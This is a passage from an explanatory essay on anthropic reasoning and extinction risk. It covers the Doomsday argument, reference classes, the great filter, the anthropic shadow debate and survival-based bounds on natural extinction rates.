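The Doomsday argument works in the same way. Someone whose birth rank is 60 billion doesn't know whether there will be 200 billion or 200 trillion humans. Someone whose rank is 150 trillion knows, and may also have quite different concerns and perhaps even a different kind of mind. If you exclude such people by limiting your reference class to the first 200 billion humans, the class is the same size on both hypotheses. Your rank is then equally probable on each, and your credence in the smaller total stays at 5%. If you include everyone, that credence rises to 98%.

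Bostrom thinks that either choice can be rational. In the abstract of his reply to Sowers in the *Preprint archive*, he calls the argument "inconclusive". He claims only that you don't have to put later humans in your own class. He also thinks the argument counts more heavily against a future with vast numbers of people very much like us, whom it would be hard to exclude, than against one whose inhabitants have little in common with us.

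The division is less clear when there are more than two possible totals. A person with a birth rank of 300 billion would know that the total isn't 200 billion, but could still wonder whether it will be 400 billion or 200 trillion. That is much the same question as ours, so doubt about the total no longer separates us from them. To keep such people out of our reference class, Bostrom has to rely on a guess about how different their lives and beliefs will be.

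### Too wide and too narrow

Bostrom avoids the widest possible class, which contains all observers, because of a group of stories about Adam and Eve. In Serpent's Advice, from his 2001 paper, the first two humans know that if they have a child, they will be expelled from Eden and have billions of descendants. The serpent tells them not to worry, arguing that if Eve gets pregnant, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable, whereas if she doesn't, they are certain to be the first two.

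Suppose the chance of pregnancy is ordinarily about one half, and that a child would lead to ten billion people in total. The probability of being among the first two is then 2 in 10 billion if Eve gets pregnant and 1 if she doesn't, so

P(pregnant | among the first two) = (1/2 × 2/10 billion) / (1/2 × 2/10 billion + 1/2 × 1),

which is about one in five billion. Medical statistics wouldn't help Eve, because they are already included in the initial one half.

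In a second story, Lazy Adam, the couple firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If the ordinary chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand, the same calculation puts the chance that no deer will come at only about one in 500,000, so Adam can stay in bed and wait for one. Another of Bostrom's characters, Quantum Joe, becomes nearly certain of a result that has a 10% chance according to quantum physics.

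These results are less absurd than they first appear. Bostrom argues that they give Adam a reason to expect the deer, not psychic powers, and that his expectation would be mistaken, like that of the Cro-Magnon who used the Doomsday argument. He also defends Joe much as Lewis defended Beauty, by arguing that Joe's knowledge of his own place in history is evidence that the physical chance leaves out. Even so, he calls the advice to Adam and Eve "deeply counterintuitive", though he allows that anyone who can accept it, as Leslie was willing to, may go on using the widest class. Everyone else can avoid it by putting Adam and Eve's early moments in a separate class from those of later people, who know that Eve had a child. Adam and Eve are then typical of their class whatever happens, and the chance of pregnancy stays at one half.

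The opposite extreme is to include only observer-moments that are indistinguishable from your own, which Bostrom calls the minimal reference class. This blocks the serpent's argument but brings back the problem of testing theories of a Big World. If the background radiation were at 3.1 kelvin, the minimal class would contain only the few deluded observers who see 2.7, as we do. Everyone in the class sees 2.7 on either theory, so the measurement counts against neither.

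The reference class needs to be only slightly wider to avoid this. If it includes people whose observations differ a little from ours, the true theory predicts that readings will cluster tightly around 2.7, while the false one predicts only a few erroneous readings there. Bostrom's constraints therefore allow a wide range of classes between the minimal and the widest, and the disputed arguments all depend on which one is used.

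### Choosing the class to suit the answer

A critic can object that this makes the theory too easy to fit to any conclusion. Bostrom excludes later people because including them gives results he finds implausible, and includes deluded observers because excluding them would undermine cosmology. He does look for a more general principle, and one suggestion in *Observation Selection Theory* is to follow the rule that would make the largest expected fraction of the observer-moments using it right. Adam and Eve's descendants, who already know the answer, might not count as using the same rule. But Bostrom notes that it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule, and that calculating how many will be right requires credences that themselves depend on the rule.

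Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will remain partly subjective, like the choice of a prior. Reasonable people can start with different credences about the world, and perhaps with different reference classes too. Scientific arguments are authoritative because they hold for almost any reasonable starting point. The inference from the background radiation meets that standard, since it holds for nearly every reference class, but the serpent's argument is weak because it requires an unusually inclusive one.

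This is the best part of Bostrom's defence, but it doesn't restore the original 5% in the Doomsday argument. The 5% depends on a narrow reference class, just as the 98% depends on a wide one. If both classes are reasonable, both answers are too, and the argument is neither established nor refuted.

Neal rejects the comparison with priors because a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a choice of reference class doesn't. He thinks that choice reflects an ethical judgement, if anything, so it shouldn't affect anyone's opinion about when humanity will end. This objection seems right, if limited. Two people could agree on every fact about future humans and their minds and still differ by 93 percentage points because only one of them includes those humans in the reference class.

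Neal instead proposes updating on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists. Suppose a particular combination of small details in Beauty's experience, such as the noises outside and her passing thoughts, has a tiny chance ε of occurring at any given awakening. The chance that it occurs at all is ε on heads and almost 2ε on tails, which gives heads a probability of 1/3 without using a reference class. Neal also shows that if you accept both the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption, the size of the reference class cancels out, provided the class is broad enough.

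A drawback of Neal's method is that it usually leads to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Neal accepts this conclusion when two theories differ in how densely observers populate the universe, but thinks no clear conclusion follows when they differ in the universe's size. For these puzzles, he also sets aside universes so large that they probably contain several observers with exactly your memories. In a universe that large, someone with your memories would almost certainly exist whatever the truth about the background radiation, so the problem of deluded observers would return.

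Emily Adlam goes further in *Against Self-Location* and denies that reason fixes such credences in advance. Bostrom leaves the choice of reference class partly open but requires you to treat yourself as a random member of the class you choose. Adlam rejects that requirement, and criticises some attempts to justify self-locating credences by analogy with ordinary cases, such as drawing a ball from an urn. If Adlam is right, even the step that Elga and Lewis share, dividing the credence in tails equally between Monday and Tuesday, is optional.

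Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue instead that the choice of reference class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. Like Neal, they start from all of a reasoner's memories, but they multiply the probability that a person with those memories exists by the probability of picking that person at random from the class. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. If the class is everyone in the two countries, her birthplace is evidence that Wales has a large share of their total population. With a flat prior for that share, her credence that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

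If Alice widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, she gets a different formula that is consistent with the first. The Welsh share of the new total is the Welsh share of the United Kingdom multiplied by the United Kingdom's share of the total, and her evidence supports higher values of both. But a class that is too small gives wrong answers. If it contains only Alice, the sampling step drops out and the method becomes Neal's.

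This doesn't help anyone escape the Doomsday argument. When Brewer and colleagues apply their method to birth rank, the probability of the evidence is proportional to 1/N for every total N at least as large as the rank, exactly as in the Self-Sampling Assumption. They describe this as a mild penalty on very large totals. Bostrom needs a class that leaves out later humans, but by their standard that class is too small for a question about how many humans there will be. They support the standard with intuitive arguments and leave the formal theory for later work, so Bostrom could reply that the standard assumes what he disputes.

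Even large reference classes can give different results. If the class contains a quadrillion non-human observers whether humanity's total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, it is only about 1.2 times as large on the second hypothesis as on the first. Your birth rank then raises your credence in the smaller total from 5% to about 6%, rather than to 98%. Brewer and colleagues' result holds if humanity's share of the class is independent of humanity's total in your prior beliefs, but here the share grows with the total. The 98% follows only if nearly all observers in the class are human, or if the number of other observers rises and falls with the number of humans.

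## What this means for estimating the risk of human extinction

A forecaster can use anthropic reasoning in two ways when estimating extinction risk. The first is to adjust the finished estimate for humanity's low birth rank, as in the Doomsday argument. The second is to correct the historical data behind the estimate, because those data come from a planet whose inhabitants survived.

### Adjusting a forecast for birth rank

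Suppose you are comparing two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live. If you accept the Doomsday argument, you multiply the odds of the smaller total by the ratio of the larger total to the smaller. The table shows the results for three starting credences.

| Credence in the smaller total beforehand | Afterwards, if the larger total is 10 times as big | Afterwards, if it is 1,000 times as big |
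|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 5% | 34% | 98% |
| 20% | 71% | 99.6% |

If the larger possible total of human lives is a thousand times the smaller, applying the doomsday argument brings a forecaster who estimated a 1% risk from studying the hazards close to one who estimated 20%. Their final estimates then depend mostly on how large a future they compared with early extinction, and so on questions such as whether people will ever settle other planets.

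*Apocalypse Now?* (2016), which accepts the argument, uses it to estimate the annual risk of a global catastrophe. After allowing for the different ways observers might be spread through the universe, it concludes that this risk exceeds 0.2%. A constant risk of 0.2% a year would add up to about 18% over a century.

Bostrom considers the argument inconclusive, so on his view a forecaster who leaves later humans out of the reference class may keep the original 5%. Someone who thinks the argument is either sound or unsound, and gives it a 10% chance of being sound, should instead take a weighted average of the two answers, which is about 14%. Bostrom's theory doesn't call for this average because it treats neither reference class as a mistake.

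### Why the Self-Indication Assumption need not be reassuring

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) cancels the Doomsday argument's increase in the probability of early extinction. But Carlsmith notes that both SIA and the Self-Sampling Assumption raise problems for the idea that we live very early in a civilisation that will fill the accessible universe. Under SIA, the problem is that we appear to be alone.

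The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "great filter" for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter will give rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The filter may lie behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours nearly always fail. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that the Self-Indication Assumption makes a filter ahead more likely. The assumption gives more weight to worlds with more observers in our position, and there are more of them if the steps leading to our stage were easy. Since we can infer from the empty sky roughly how strong the whole filter must be, the easier those steps were, the harder the remaining ones must be.

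The example in *SIA doomsday* has three planets and three stages of life, with our stage in the middle. In every possible world, exactly one planet reaches the last stage. If the filter comes before the first stage, only one planet has life, and the populations of the three stages are 1, 1 and 1. If the filter comes between the first stage and ours, the populations are 3, 1 and 1. If it comes after our stage, they are 3, 3 and 1. The three worlds start out equally likely. Weighting them by total population gives odds of 3:5:7, and learning that we are in the middle stage changes the odds to 1:1:3. The probability that the filter is ahead of us therefore rises from 1/3 to 3/5. With a million planets instead of three, the final odds would be 1:1:1,000,000.

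The cancellation that defeats the ordinary Doomsday argument doesn't help here. Humanity has one 60 billionth member whether its total is large or small, but many more civilisations reach our stage if the filter comes late.

Hanson responded in *Very Bad News* that he would "drastically increase" his estimate of existential risk, meaning the risk that something will end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Beware future filters*, he adds that even a small remaining part of the filter would matter. If only one star in 10²⁰ ever produces a wave of colonisation, a tenth of the filter on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 100, so with that much still ahead we would have a 1% chance of producing one. The other 99% could include futures in which our descendants survive but permanently prevent anyone from leaving.

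An early supporter of the argument withdrew that support in *SIA won't doom you*, on the grounds that any argument about the filter depends on time, and we know roughly how old the galaxy is. A later version takes this into account. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, model civilisations that arise at random, some of which then expand in all directions until they fill every galaxy they reach. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations like ours arise, q the chance that one of them goes on to expand, and v the speed of expansion. The number of civilisations that find themselves at today's date in unoccupied space is then proportional to

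γ × exp(−γqv³s),

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the fraction of space that nobody has yet filled. Olson and Ord are extremely uncertain about γ and give equal prior weight to each order of magnitude over a wide range. Summing over all these values gives each combination of q and v a weight of 1/(qv³), and the date drops out. A prior P(q) therefore becomes P(q)/q. If you thought it equally likely that half of all civilisations expand and that one in 200 does, you should now be 99% confident of the lower figure.

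If q is the product of several independent probabilities, such as those of surviving long enough and then choosing to expand, the same adjustment applies to each of them. Olson and Ord conclude that every independent danger common to all civilisations at our stage becomes more probable, even though civilisations may also fail to expand for harmless reasons, such as a lack of interest.

They also propose a test. Someone who thinks top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light are equally likely should become 99.9% confident of the lower one, because slower expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours. If much faster spacecraft turned out to be practical, that would discredit this prediction and, with it, the pessimistic one about survival. But the test becomes weaker if surveys of the sky find no expanding civilisations. By their own formula, a survey that would have detected half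 of all visible expanding civilisations, but found none, would reduce the 99.9% to about 63%. A perfect survey that found none would bring it back to 50%, and fast spacecraft would then no longer discredit the prediction about survival. The lower estimate of q would remain in either case.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates that self-spreading technology travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would by now occupy more than 99.9% of space if even one star in about 10¹⁶ had launched it. Kipping assumes that occupied regions contain no observers like us. On that assumption, we would find our surroundings empty even if the universe were nearly full, so an observation selection effect already limits what we can infer from their emptiness.

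The most direct reply to Grace accepts the Self-Indication Assumption and applies it to simulated people too. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, point out that an intergalactic civilisation could run computer simulations of vast numbers of people in our apparent situation. The assumption then favours worlds where some civilisations get past the filter and run such simulations, and makes it likely that we are in one. This undercuts the inference about unsimulated civilisations, but it isn't very reassuring. If we aren't simulated, Grace's argument applies to us as before, and if we are, the simulation may well end before our descendants colonise anything.

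Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), extends the argument to the Self-Sampling Assumption and Neal's method, and finds that all of them can raise the estimated risk. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, also by Grace, explains that the result under the Self-Sampling Assumption depends on the reference class. A class that includes people beyond the next obstacle produces something like the Doomsday argument. If the class contains only civilisations at our own stage, our being at that stage is no evidence of where the filter lies, so the three worlds in the example stay equally likely. Bostrom can therefore avoid this argument in the same way as the original Doomsday argument.

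### The anthropic shadow

Geologists can estimate how often large asteroids strike the Earth by counting and dating craters. But if a recent impact had prevented humans from evolving, nobody would be here to date its crater. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom gave this gap in the record its name and argued that it makes us underestimate natural risks.

Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe, which occurs with probability P in some past interval. Q is the probability that there are observers today even though it occurred. The paper describes Q as the probability of human survival, while an earlier version, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), also counts disasters that left evolution on a course that could still lead to humans. Without the catastrophe, the model takes it as certain that observers exist. By Bayes' rule, the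 probability that observers find the catastrophe in their past is

P(catastrophe | observers) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability P = 0.5 of striking a planet, and observers survive it with probability Q = 0.1. Among a thousand planets like Earth, it strikes 500 and leaves observers on 50 of them. The 500 planets that escaped are also inhabited, so the catastrophe appears in the past of 50 out of 550 inhabited planets, or about 9%. The real probability, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events certain to extinguish humanity.

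They expect the bias to affect estimates that rely mainly on traces found on Earth, such as those for asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. It hardly affects estimates of the risk that a black hole will hit the Earth, because astronomers can base those on what they know about our part of the galaxy.

One controversial application is to the safety of particle colliders. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we would have found the Earth intact however dangerous such collisions were. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid this problem by using the ages of planets. If something regularly destroyed planets,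 observers would tend to live on ones that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that a factor in their derivation has no sensible justification.

### Is survival evidence?

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is necessary. Given that life has survived, the record tends to show fewer catastrophes than the true rate would predict. But survival is also evidence that dangerous events are rare, and the two effects cancel. With a long enough record, the observed frequency is therefore a good guide to the true rate.

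An example with invented numbers shows the cancellation. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in each million years is either 50% or 5%, each catastrophe leaves a 10% chance of survival, and we find no catastrophe in the last ten million years. The chance of finding none is about 0.1% at the higher rate and 60% at the lower one, so this evidence favours the lower rate by about 600 to 1. Someone who takes survival for granted considers only planets that survived. About 39% of these had no catastrophe at the higher rate and 95% at the lower, which favours the lower rate by only 2.5 to 1. The rest of the evidence comes from survival itself, which is about 250 times more probable at the lower rate.

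Thomas also reconsiders the fishing net example that Bostrom borrowed from Eddington. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its wide holes would be evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, a record without fatal catastrophes adds no evidence about the risk once we know that we are here, but our being here is still some evidence about it.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow have to deny that survival is evidence of lower risk. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, tests this position with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in a thousand, the other fires once in a thousand, and you don't know which you have. If you learned nothing from surviving the first shot, you would have no reason to keep the same gun for the second. But you have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds if you keep your gun, and about a one in a thousand chance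 if you switch.

The essay finds one way to defend the anthropic shadow. If there are very many inhabited planets, some will survive whatever the rate of catastrophes, so we should expect someone to be around to examine the record. But this makes our survival uninformative only if the reference class is limited to observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. If the class includes all observers at all times, our planet's survival counts as evidence again, and any remaining adjustment is a form of the Doomsday argument. The shadow also disappears under the Self-Indication Assumption.

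The criticism shows that the anthropic shadow fails as a general correction to risk estimates. Its formula correctly describes what survivors find on average, but it doesn't follow that survivors should raise their estimates of the risk. Bostrom's theory may still allow someone to choose the narrow reference class that the correction needs. By his own standard, though, a conclusion that depends so heavily on that choice isn't scientifically rigorous. The Doomsday argument needs a wide reference class, so a forecaster can't apply both corrections at full strength without switching reference classes.

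### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use how long humans have survived to put an upper bound on the total extinction risk from all natural causes, including unknown ones. If the annual extinction rate is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of one in 14,000, humans would have had about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years. The bound is stricter if the survival record starts earlier.

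| Start of the record | Annual rate at which survival has a 1 in 10 chance | Annual rate at which it has a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Human fossils from Ethiopia, about 200,000 years ago | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Human fossils from Morocco, about 315,000 years ago | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

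These are statements about how well each rate fits the record. Turning them into credences about the rate also requires a prior.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then test whether survivorship bias could undermine the result. They suppose that early humans had to pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before anybody could study the record, and consider only histories in which humans did so. In their first model, the step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if the step would normally take more than 20 billion years, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, because when extinction is frequent, the few populations that reach the step must have reached it quickly. If humans typically lasted only a thousand years, the populations that reached the step would look back on about a thousand years of history, not 200,000.

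Two other models, one in which the rate rises over time and one that requires several steps in sequence, produce a serious bias only with extreme settings. For a typical observer to see a record of about 200,000 years at the one-in-14,000 extinction rate, the chance of completing the process within 10,000 years has to be below one in a trillion. In the fourth model, the process always takes a fixed time, and if that time is nearly 200,000 years, the record provides almost no information about the extinction rate.

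Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such rigid timetables implausible. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The timing therefore varied a great deal, though this is only indirect evidence about how soon science could have appeared. Thomas would say that the test was unnecessary, because survival counts as evidence from the start. Either way, the bound holds unless the timetable was almost fixed.

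Other evidence also suggests that the natural extinction rate is low. Fossil estimates of extinction rates for mammals go no higher than about 1.8 per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, provides a more direct test of the anthropic shadow. Ćirković and colleagues describe it as possibly a near-extinction that left about a thousand people alive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite later evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most other great apes show no population collapse at the time. If our survival had been extraordinarily lucky, we would expect more damage to other species.

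### Dangers without a long record

The bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Our ancestors' survival is evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but not from nuclear weapons, which they never faced. By the same formula, even with a constant annual extinction risk of almost 3%, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving about eighty years with nuclear weapons. This upper limit on annual risk is about 2,500 times higher than the one for natural risks.

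Human activity can also make an old danger worse. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, or modern travel might spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The natural record still helps a little in estimating these risks. Anyone who thinks a natural disease now has more than a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the strictest bound.

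Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this relies far more on speculation. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, even the lower figure implies an extinction risk of about one in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the weakest bound on natural risk. They also mention extreme climate change, biotechnology and artificial general intelligence as possible risks. Humanity's long survival without these dangers provides no useful frequency for estimating their risk, so a forecaster has to study how each might arise and what could prevent it.
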